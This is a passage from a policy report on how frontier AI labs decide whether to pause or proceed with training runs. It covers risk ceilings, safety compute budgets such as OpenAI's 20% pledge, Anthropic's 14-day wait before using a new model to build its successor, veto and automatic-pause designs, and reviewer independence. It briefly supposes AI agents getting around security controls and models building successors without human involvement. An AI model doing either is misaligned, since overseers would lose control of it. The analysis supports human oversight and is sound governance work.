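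Huemer's discussion of juries shows why neither measure is satisfactory on its own. If jurors also had to count the risk that other juries would convict innocent people, they would need ever stronger proof as more trials took place. If they counted only the risk from their own trials, the right standard of proof would depend on how many trials they had sat through. Likewise, an AI company that counts everyone's risk may have to stop because a rival is reckless, while companies that each count only the risk they add can together exceed any limit.

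The RSP considers both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to get regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the Risk Report. These requirements make the reasoning visible, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do.

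The RSP defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But some of those risks may be avoidable, because a rival may be rushing only in the expectation that Anthropic will rush. If so, Anthropic's own pace helps raise the baseline that makes its models' marginal risk look small.

### The invented case

To apply a yearly ceiling, suppose the invented lab has already released two models this year, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of severe harm. The table uses the central estimate for the new run, which is 10 in 10,000 without the safeguard.

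| Rule | 1 March, without the safeguard | 26 April, with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pure priority, counting only the lab's own models | Does not start | Does not start, because some risk remains |
| Pure priority, counting the rival's models too | Depends on a guess about how the rival would respond | Depends on the same guess |
| Ceiling of 10 in 10,000 for each decision | Starts, with no margin | Starts |
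| Ceiling of 10 in 10,000 for the whole year | Waits | Starts if the safeguard removes at least 40% of the risk |

If the risk is 1 in 100, the upper estimate, the safeguard would have to remove 94% of it to meet the yearly ceiling. Under either ceiling, the $50 million weekly cost of delay is irrelevant while the risk is too high. Managers therefore lose the argument they are most likely to use, but they gain a reason to press for a lower risk estimate.

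A marginal ceiling would give a stranger result. Suppose the lab may add no more than 5 in 10,000 to the risk from models already available. On 1 March it has to wait, because going ahead would add 10 in 10,000. On 10 May the rival releases a similar model with a risk of 9 in 10,000, and going ahead would now add only 3 in 10,000, for a total of 12. The lab could then start even if its engineers had still not finished the safeguard, although the total risk would be higher than the 10 in 10,000 that required it to wait in March.

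## Fixed safety budgets and waiting periods

Any ceiling on risk gives managers a reason to press for a lower estimate. Budget ratios and waiting periods remove that reason, because nobody has to estimate a risk to apply them. A budget ratio is a fixed share of compute, staff or money that must go to safety work. A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a company may use a model for a stated purpose.

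### Safety's share of the total

A budget ratio requires that

safety spending ÷ total spending ≥ k,

where k is the set share, such as 20%. The company still has to decide what counts as safety spending, which total to use and over what period to measure both. Suppose a lab uses half its compute to serve customers and half for research, and gives 6% of the research half to safety. Safety then gets 6% of research compute but only 3% of all compute.

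The best-known call for a fixed safety budget is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities. The one-third figure reflects a view about the relative priority of the two kinds of work, not a calculation of what safety would cost.

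Companies seldom publish figures to compare with this target. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what Bengio and Hinton asked for, although their target covered spending and included work on ethical use.

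One week is a small sample, and safety work needs more than compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had since also taken dozens of engineers and researchers off core capability work and reassigned them to safeguards, security and alignment, and that more than 100 others were following in November. A ratio based on compute might not have reflected that change, which a ratio based on staff would have shown.

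### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed safety budget on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was reset every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. Leike resigned in May 2024, before OpenAI disbanded the team, and wrote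 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

The promise's wording made it hard to prove a breach. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the final year. Under the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise. The announcement also said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could argue that compute used by other teams should count.

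The team also had no way to enforce its claim. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. So the managers who ran the rest of OpenAI's research also decided whether the safety team got its share. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for more compute, and he stopped working at the company after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

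### Why the base year matters

The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount stayed the same as the company grew. If total compute grows g-fold each year, that amount is 20% ÷ gᵗ of the total after t years.

| Years after the promise | Share if compute triples yearly | Share if compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5% |
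| 2 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

These growth rates are realistic. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was almost $40 billion. One-fifth of its 2023 spending would be about $87 million, or 0.2% of the 2026 rate.

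A pledge of a fixed amount of compute also becomes easier to keep as a lab grows. If OpenAI's pledge meant one-fifth of a single year's compute at the 2023 level, and the company's compute has tripled every year since, it could now supply the whole amount by giving the safety team all its machines for less than three days.

A safety budget set as a share of current compute grows as the lab's compute grows. With compute tripling every year, 10% of the current total would overtake a fixed budget of 20% of the starting total in under eight months. But the safety team would have to find good uses for three times as much compute each year, and it might not be able to recruit researchers that fast.

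### Relabelling

A company that has to devote a set share of its resources to safety can do more safety work, or it can call more of its existing work safety. The label is often hard to dispute. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew largely out of safety research and then made chatbots much more useful to paying customers. Monitoring could also count as safety work. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. A company that counted similar monitoring could already be devoting 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, of its compute to safety without doing any safety research.

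*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the law require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on "transparent" safety work, meaning that they publish the results and nearly all the code. The group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could separate them. The proposal is meant to avoid relying on that distinction, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

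The minimum would start at about 5%, which is low enough to be harmless even if companies spent it all on capabilities. If the arrangement produced useful safety research, the government could raise it to about 25%. However, a company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best models and production code out of them, and so learn less about the systems it uses. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as any that reveals a model's architecture, and would have auditors rule on other requests.

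An auditor also needs a reliable total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work in a database, recording the chip-hours, user, model and type of task. The company would publish the shares, and auditors would check them against the log. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6% of all compute, an auditor could enforce a 25% minimum fairly well, but the error would be as large as a 6% safety share.

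### Spending on safety and being safe

A company can spend its whole safety budget honestly and still be in danger, because the ratio measures only inputs. Britain's Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems spent four years on the Nimrod safety case and missed the fault that destroyed the aircraft. Extra compute may also do little for a safety problem if the work is held back by a lack of people or ideas.

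There is nevertheless an economic argument for fixing the share in advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among improving capabilities, improving safety and serving customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, choosing the share before knowing how well safety research would work did nearly as well as choosing it afterward, except when safety work also advanced capabilities, the overlap that worries the AI Futures Project.

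In Gan's model, a ratio can also reduce danger without delaying anything. If the extra safety compute would otherwise have served customers, the lab still reaches each new capability on the same date. In a scenario where going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving that compute to safety early lowers the chance to 51%. Where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. If they are even roughly right, a budget ratio is worth having, though it would not serve as a rule for pausing or proceeding.

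Fixed compute ratios would amount to a pause if they left no compute for development, for example by requiring 100% for outside customers. The AI Futures Project considers requiring 70% for outside customers and 25% for transparent safety work, which leaves 5% for capabilities. Its calculations assume that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective share for capabilities 10%.

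A constant share also slows development at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project calculates that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models could help with safety research.

### Error budgets in software

Software companies already use a ratio that stops work. Google engineers described it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) as an error budget. The team responsible for an online service first sets a target for reliability, and the failures that the target allows are its budget. What remains at any moment is

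(1 − target) × requests − failed requests.

If a service receives 10 million requests in four weeks and its target is for 99.9% to succeed, its budget is 10,000 failed requests. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new features. Once it is gone, they release only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

Error budgets work partly because failures are frequent and computers count them. They also give the people who want to keep releasing a reason to be careful, since each failure brings a freeze closer. A reliability team can point to a limit that everyone accepted before the release was due, whereas a safety team with a budget ratio still has to ask for its share.

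An AI company cannot allow even one catastrophe, so its safety budget would have to count smaller failures. It might, for example, permit three confirmed cases a month in which an AI agent gets around a security control, and start no new training run after a fourth. But the company can count only the cases it detects, so the better its monitoring, the sooner the freeze would come. Someone other than the team that wants the run would therefore have to control the monitoring.

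Managers can also waive an error budget, just as Lawrence Mulloy repeatedly waived NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joints.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Waiting periods became a serious proposal for AI on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The wait applies to research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the new model straight away, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Dario Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might become longer.

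Amodei also wants the law to impose a longer wait for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal, one of five principles for regulating frontier companies, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

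Both waits are meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei does not object to that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build another, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. It is hard to say which uses between those extremes are too dangerous, so a waiting period restricts all of them for a time.

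Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for the industry. The Straits Times interprets this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models that investors consider crucial. Amodei defends the wait by saying that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

The 14-day wait may yet become part of a written policy. Anthropic aims to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 and has promised to explain why if it decides not to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

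### How much a wait slows development

A waiting period slows development most when each model is essential to building the next one and no other work fills the wait. In that case, if a development cycle normally lasts C days, a wait of w days lengthens it to C + w days, and the pace falls to C ÷ (C + w) of what it was.

| Wait | 90-day cycle becomes | Models a year | 30-day cycle becomes | Models a year |
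|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 4.1 | 30 days | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 104 days | 3.5 | 44 days | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 2.4 | 90 days | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 2.0 | 120 days | 3.0 |

On a 90-day cycle, Anthropic's wait would reduce the pace by 13%. On a 30-day cycle, it would reduce the pace by 32%, and a 90-day wait would reduce it by 75%. The rule therefore has more effect as AI speeds up research. Even if building a model took no time, a company could complete at most six cycles a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. This is what Amodei means by calling the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

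The AI Futures Project notes that a waiting period has an advantage when people disagree about the danger. Someone who doubts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should expect to lose little by waiting, and so has less reason to oppose it.

Researchers would spend much of the wait on other work, such as preparing data and running experiments, and could keep using the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, over several generations of models, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were small because the best model already in use was only slightly behind the new one.

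Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's model to estimate delays to earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delayed them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland still rates the 14-day wait above Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run, which delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model. The results are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

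Häggström reached a more generous figure for the total delay from the 14-day wait by supposing that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them. Six waits add up to 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, whatever its competitors do.

Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that waits of 60 to 90 days would not provide that much time. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of about nine months, which would do more but be harder for one country to sustain. Amodei says in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland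 accepts that a slowdown of many years would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker models to copy and fewer advances to steal.

### What an inspector would have to check

A waiting period avoids most enforcement problems. It begins automatically, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous or damage a career by ordering a stop. An inspector can tell whether the company broke the rule by comparing the date when training ended with the date when staff first used the model for research.

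Deciding which models must wait, and when the wait starts, takes more judgement. Anthropic's wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could divide a large advance into small ones and say that none of them qualified. The wait also starts after training, so a company could use an unfinished checkpoint for research unless the rule covered checkpoints.

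Someone also has to decide which research improves capabilities. Anthropic's exemption for safety work is sensible, since it lets safety staff study the new model before anyone uses it to build another. But it brings back the problem of capabilities research being relabelled as safety work. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too easy for companies to exploit. Anthropic can also shorten or abandon its wait without anyone else's consent, because the experiment is voluntary.

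### When the time runs out

The strongest objection to waiting periods is that they can end with nothing fixed. Fourteen days after training, Anthropic may use a new model for research even if its staff spent the time on something else. If testing turned up a serious problem on the thirteenth day, the waiting period would give the company no reason to hold off past the fourteenth, and managers might treat its end as permission to proceed.

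Some deadlines favour the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline. The requirement would therefore weaken whenever the centre was short of staff. Faster development would make this worse, because more models would arrive while the time allowed for each stayed the same.

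The effect of a deadline thus depends on what happens when it passes. The invented lab described earlier had two weeks to resolve an unclear test result, after which it had to treat its model as having crossed the threshold. That deadline gave managers who wanted to proceed a reason to finish the tests. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticises, the same managers would gain if the tests were late.

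### The invented case

The invented lab promised safety 20% of its compute and gives it 12%. Whether this breaks the promise depends on which year's compute the 20% refers to. If the lab meant its current compute, it is eight percentage points short. If it meant the compute it had a year ago, and its compute has since tripled, it only had to give 6.7% of the current total and gives almost twice that.

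Even a clear breach would not stop the run on 1 March unless the rule imposed a freeze. Suppose the lab cannot start a run until safety's average share over the previous 12 weeks reaches 20%. If it raises the share to 24% on 1 March, the average rises by one percentage point a week and reaches 20% on 26 April. The safeguard happens to be ready on the same day. If the lab raised the share to 36% instead, it could start on 29 March, when the safeguard would be half built.

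For the waiting periods, suppose the lab finished training its current model on 1 February and needs that model's help with the new run.

| Rule | Earliest start | Cost of delay | Safeguard at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for safety, no freeze | 1 March | None | Needs 8 more weeks |
| 20% for safety, with a freeze (share raised to 36%) | 29 March | $200 million | Needs 4 more weeks |
| 20% for safety, with a freeze (share raised to 24%) | 26 April | $400 million | Finished |
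| 14-day wait | 1 March, since the wait ended on 15 February | None | Needs 8 more weeks |
| 60-day wait | 2 April | $229 million | Needs more than 3 more weeks |
| 90-day wait | 2 May | $443 million | Finished 6 days earlier |

If the lab can manage with its previous model, it may start on 1 March under any of the three waits, because they restrict using the current model, not training a new one. The dates would also be the same whether the chance of severe harm was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

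The lab could require both a 60-day wait and a finished safeguard, in which case it would start on 26 April. But someone would have to confirm that the safeguard worked, and if that person reported to the managers who wanted the run, the lab would again be relying on a judgement made under pressure.

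## Who inside the company can stop a run

Every rule so far leaves some judgement to people, such as whether a safeguard works or whether a risk is acceptable. Much depends on who those people are and what they would lose by stopping a run. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that control requires someone who can spot serious trouble, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it has done, and who would face consequences for failing to act. McKee adds that outsiders can check a company's answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI and Anthropic identify the offices that decide, while Google DeepMind does not.

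### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments. It approves the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm and recommends safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

Only the board committee is above the chief executive. In September 2024, Peters reported for The Verge that the committee would have the authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. It can use that power only late in the process, because a launch comes after training and often after months of internal use. Company leaders also brief the committee on safety evaluations, so much of its information comes from the people whose decisions it reviews.

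The board has had the right to reverse a decision since the first draft of the framework in 2023. OpenAI had by then overhauled its board, after the previous directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. The episode showed later directors that they could lose their seats if they overruled a chief executive, although the dispute with Altman was not over a launch.

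These arrangements may change soon. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's staff draft each Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the RSP, these two make Anthropic's "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

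The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, but this may not amount to a veto, because the policy's procedures do not cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, oversees how staff carry it out and receives reports of violations. That is a lot to ask of one employee, who would have to stand up to the chief executive in a dispute.

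When Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the chief executive and the officer cannot decide alone. The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and either can block it. This puts a check where the temptation is greatest, because a company can nearly always point to a rival. But the chief executive and the officer choose which reasons to give, so they can keep the decision to themselves by resting their case on the model's benefits and mentioning rivals only in passing. However, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and some of them would probably know if the rival had been the real reason.

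Anthropic may put a model into internal use between reports, in which case it discusses in the next report whether the decision was reasonable. By then, staff may have been using the model for months.

### What Google DeepMind discloses

Google DeepMind devotes one paragraph of its framework to governance. In it, the company describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. It does not say who sits on its "appropriate governance function" or who can overrule that body.

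An outsider cannot tell whether Google's reviewers have ever refused a launch, or whether the manager who wants the launch is one of them. The structure may still work well, since a company of Google's size has long experience with internal review.

### Vetoes and automatic pauses

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would let the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a reinforcement-learning run, IT之家 reports. The advisory group under the Preparedness Framework has less power, because leadership can reject its advice even when its members are unanimous.

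The guidelines also make the research leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. This accountability gives them a reason to get the case right. It also means one of the vetoes may belong to someone whose department wants the run and who is unlikely to be the first to object.

The automatic pause stops a run when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so nobody needs the courage to stop it themselves. Similarly, some trains brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle.

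However, someone on duty could acknowledge the alert within the time limit and let the run continue without fixing the problem. The pause therefore guards against inattention much better than against a team that has seen the warning and wants to carry on. A company could strengthen it by setting a second deadline for resolving the alert, and by occasionally staging false alerts to confirm that the run stops.

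### What several vetoes achieve

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each catches a dangerous run half the time. A dangerous run gets through only if all three miss it, so the chance that at least one stops it is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

The price is more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly stops a safe run one time in ten, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

The outcome depends heavily on how many reviewers have to object.

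| Who must object to stop the run | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 50% | 2.8% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches no more dangerous runs than a single reviewer would, but it stops far fewer safe ones. If missing a dangerous run is the worse mistake, it is better to let each reviewer veto a run alone.

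People who hold a veto should expect most of the runs they stop to be safe. If 10 runs in 100 are dangerous, three people who can each veto a run will together stop about 9 of the dangerous runs and about 24 of the 90 safe ones, so nearly three in four stops are mistakes. Managers who see that record may conclude that the reviewers are too nervous, even though the system is working as intended.

Whether vetoes are worth their cost depends on how quickly the company can clear up false alarms. In every 100 runs, three vetoes stop about 15 more safe runs and nearly 4 more dangerous ones than a single reviewer would. A stopped run costs the invented lab $50 million a week, so if each false alarm takes one week to clear up, the lab pays about $205 million for each extra dangerous run stopped. If such a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $400 billion of harm, stopping it is worth $400 million,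 which is more than the vetoes cost. If each false alarm lasts eight weeks, the cost rises to about $1.6 billion and the vetoes are no longer worth it. A company that grants vetoes should therefore also arrange for a fast second review of the evidence.

### When the reviewers share a boss

The 87.5% figure assumes that the three reviewers do not all fail for the same reason. But a head of research, a head of safety and a chief scientist all report to the same chief executive, and each knows when that person badly wants a run. They also read the same safety case, so if one of them misses a flaw, the others may miss it too.

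Say the chief executive's wishes silence all three reviewers in 40% of dangerous runs, and in the rest they judge independently as before. They then stop

0.6 × 0.875 = 52.5%

of dangerous runs, hardly more than one independent reviewer would stop alone. If the pressure silenced them in more than 43% of dangerous runs, they would do worse than that reviewer.

Adding more reviewers who answer to the same chief executive does not help much. A fourth would raise the share of dangerous runs caught from 52.5% to about 56%, and no number of them could raise it above 60%. A fourth reviewer of the same ability who did not answer to the chief executive would raise it to about 76%, because that person would still catch half the dangerous runs on which the others kept quiet. Anthropic's Trust is closer to having that independence than any of OpenAI's three reviewers, but it has a veto only when marginal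 risk is central.

### How medical trials decide when to stop

Medicine has long handed this decision to outsiders. In many large trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians examines the results while the trial is running. Often only the committee and the statisticians who serve it can see how each group of patients is doing, so neither the sponsor nor the doctors treating the patients can react to an early trend they like. The trial's plan sets the review dates and how strong the evidence must be at each review to justify stopping. The committee usually recommends and the sponsor formally decides, but a sponsor that ignored a warning of harm would have to defend itself to regulators and ethics boards.

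The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States shows that such a committee can act against accepted medical opinion. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they believed this saved lives. In April 1989, investigators stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the advice of the trial's monitoring board. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

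Committees need stricter limits when they test the data more than once, because every test is another chance for a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of suggesting an effect. If a committee tests the growing data at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

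Statisticians keep the total chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look at the data. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter significance level at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that start very strict and then relax. With five looks, the first requires a result that chance alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials, while the last uses a level of about 4%.

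An AI company faces the same problem in reverse, since its managers may keep testing until a result lets them go ahead. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time. A team that runs five independent tests and accepts any pass will clear a dangerous model 41% of the time. To keep that rate at 10%, each test could be wrong only about 2% of the time. The company should decide in advance how many tests it will run, and require stronger evidence of safety the more tests it allows. Trial committees often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, and a lab has the same reason to make a pause easier to justify than a go-ahead.

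The comparison is imperfect. A trial counts deaths in two similar groups of patients, but a lab has no second group and cannot wait for catastrophes to happen before deciding whether to stop. Its committee would have to set limits on substitutes, such as scores on capability tests or the number of times an agent gets around a security control. The lab could still copy the trial committee's independence and its practice of setting limits before anyone has seen the results.

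### Reporting a problem from below

Most people who first notice a problem have no veto, and their warnings may not reach those who do. The top officials who approved the Challenger launch, for example, never heard the engineers' objections. A reporting channel is meant to carry such warnings past managers who might hold them back.

Anthropic says staff can report possible breaches of the RSP, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board on reports every quarter. It must notify the board promptly if a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk.

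Employees can use the channel to report breaches of the policy, but the policy seldom requires a stop. An employee who thinks a run is dangerous but believes Anthropic has followed every procedure has no breach to report. They could still speak publicly, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns. But this promise covers criticism and does not release anyone from a duty of confidentiality.

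When OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents in September, it was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its training guidelines also call for regular internal updates during investigations of serious misbehaviour by a model. Employees can apply to see the original records and samples of the model's output, 卜淑情 reports. This access matters because employees with doubts need evidence to be taken seriously. Google DeepMind mentions no reporting channel or protection from retaliation in the governance section of its framework.

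None of these channels stops a run by itself. A report starts an investigation, and the run can continue in the meantime unless someone with authority stops it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the week before. All three worked close to the decisions described here. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

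OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It did not describe the violations. The company also insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

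The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and maintain that they followed the working norms of the time. They sent it to the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and warned that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

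The public evidence does not include an account of what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether dismissing them was fair. OpenAI has good reason to protect its secrets, because details of its models and security could help attackers or rivals. The researchers may also have broken a written rule while doing what colleagues had treated as normal.

Whatever the answer, other employees have seen people lose their jobs after a dispute that, by Korbak's account, was about contact with an outside evaluator. Some will now be more careful about such contact than the rules require. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may share with evaluators and by letting the board committee review the dismissal of anyone who works on safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House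 of Representatives later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight exists.

### The invented case

Suppose the head of safety at the invented lab wants to wait until 26 April for the safeguard, while the chief executive and everyone else in charge want to start on 1 March.

| Chain of decision | Who decides | What the head of safety's objection does |
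|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate | Informs a recommendation that the chief executive can reject. The board could reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist | Stops the run if it is reinforcement learning. Has no such force during pretraining |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Counts as internal feedback. The board and the Trust must also approve if the rival's release is central to the argument |
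| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Unclear, since further training needs adequate security but no safety case |
| Committee modelled on medical trials | Independent members, under limits set in advance | Makes no difference, because the committee applies its limit whether or not anyone objects |

Under Anthropic's chain, the board and the Trust get a say if the chief executive openly argues that the lab must not fall behind a less careful rival whose release is ten weeks away, but not if the chief executive argues only that the worrying test result is probably noise. This is odd, because the run and its risk are the same in both cases.

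The head of safety can personally stop the run only under the September guidelines, and only if it is a reinforcement-learning run. Even then, the veto has to last eight weeks, which would cost the company $400 million. A chief executive who could replace the head of safety in March might get the run approved before the safeguard was ready. The lab could prevent this by requiring the board's consent to remove a reviewer whose veto is in force.

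## What the revision histories of the frameworks show

A company that wants to proceed can keep its reviewers and change the rule they apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks, in several cases within days of launching a model. Some revisions fixed rules that nobody could follow as written. Others removed a requirement shortly before the company might have had to meet it. The most important of these ended Anthropic's promise to pause.

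### Three years of revisions

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published the first FSF on 17 May 2024. The table lists the main changes since then and the part of the rule each one affected.

| Date | Version | Main change | Part of the rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
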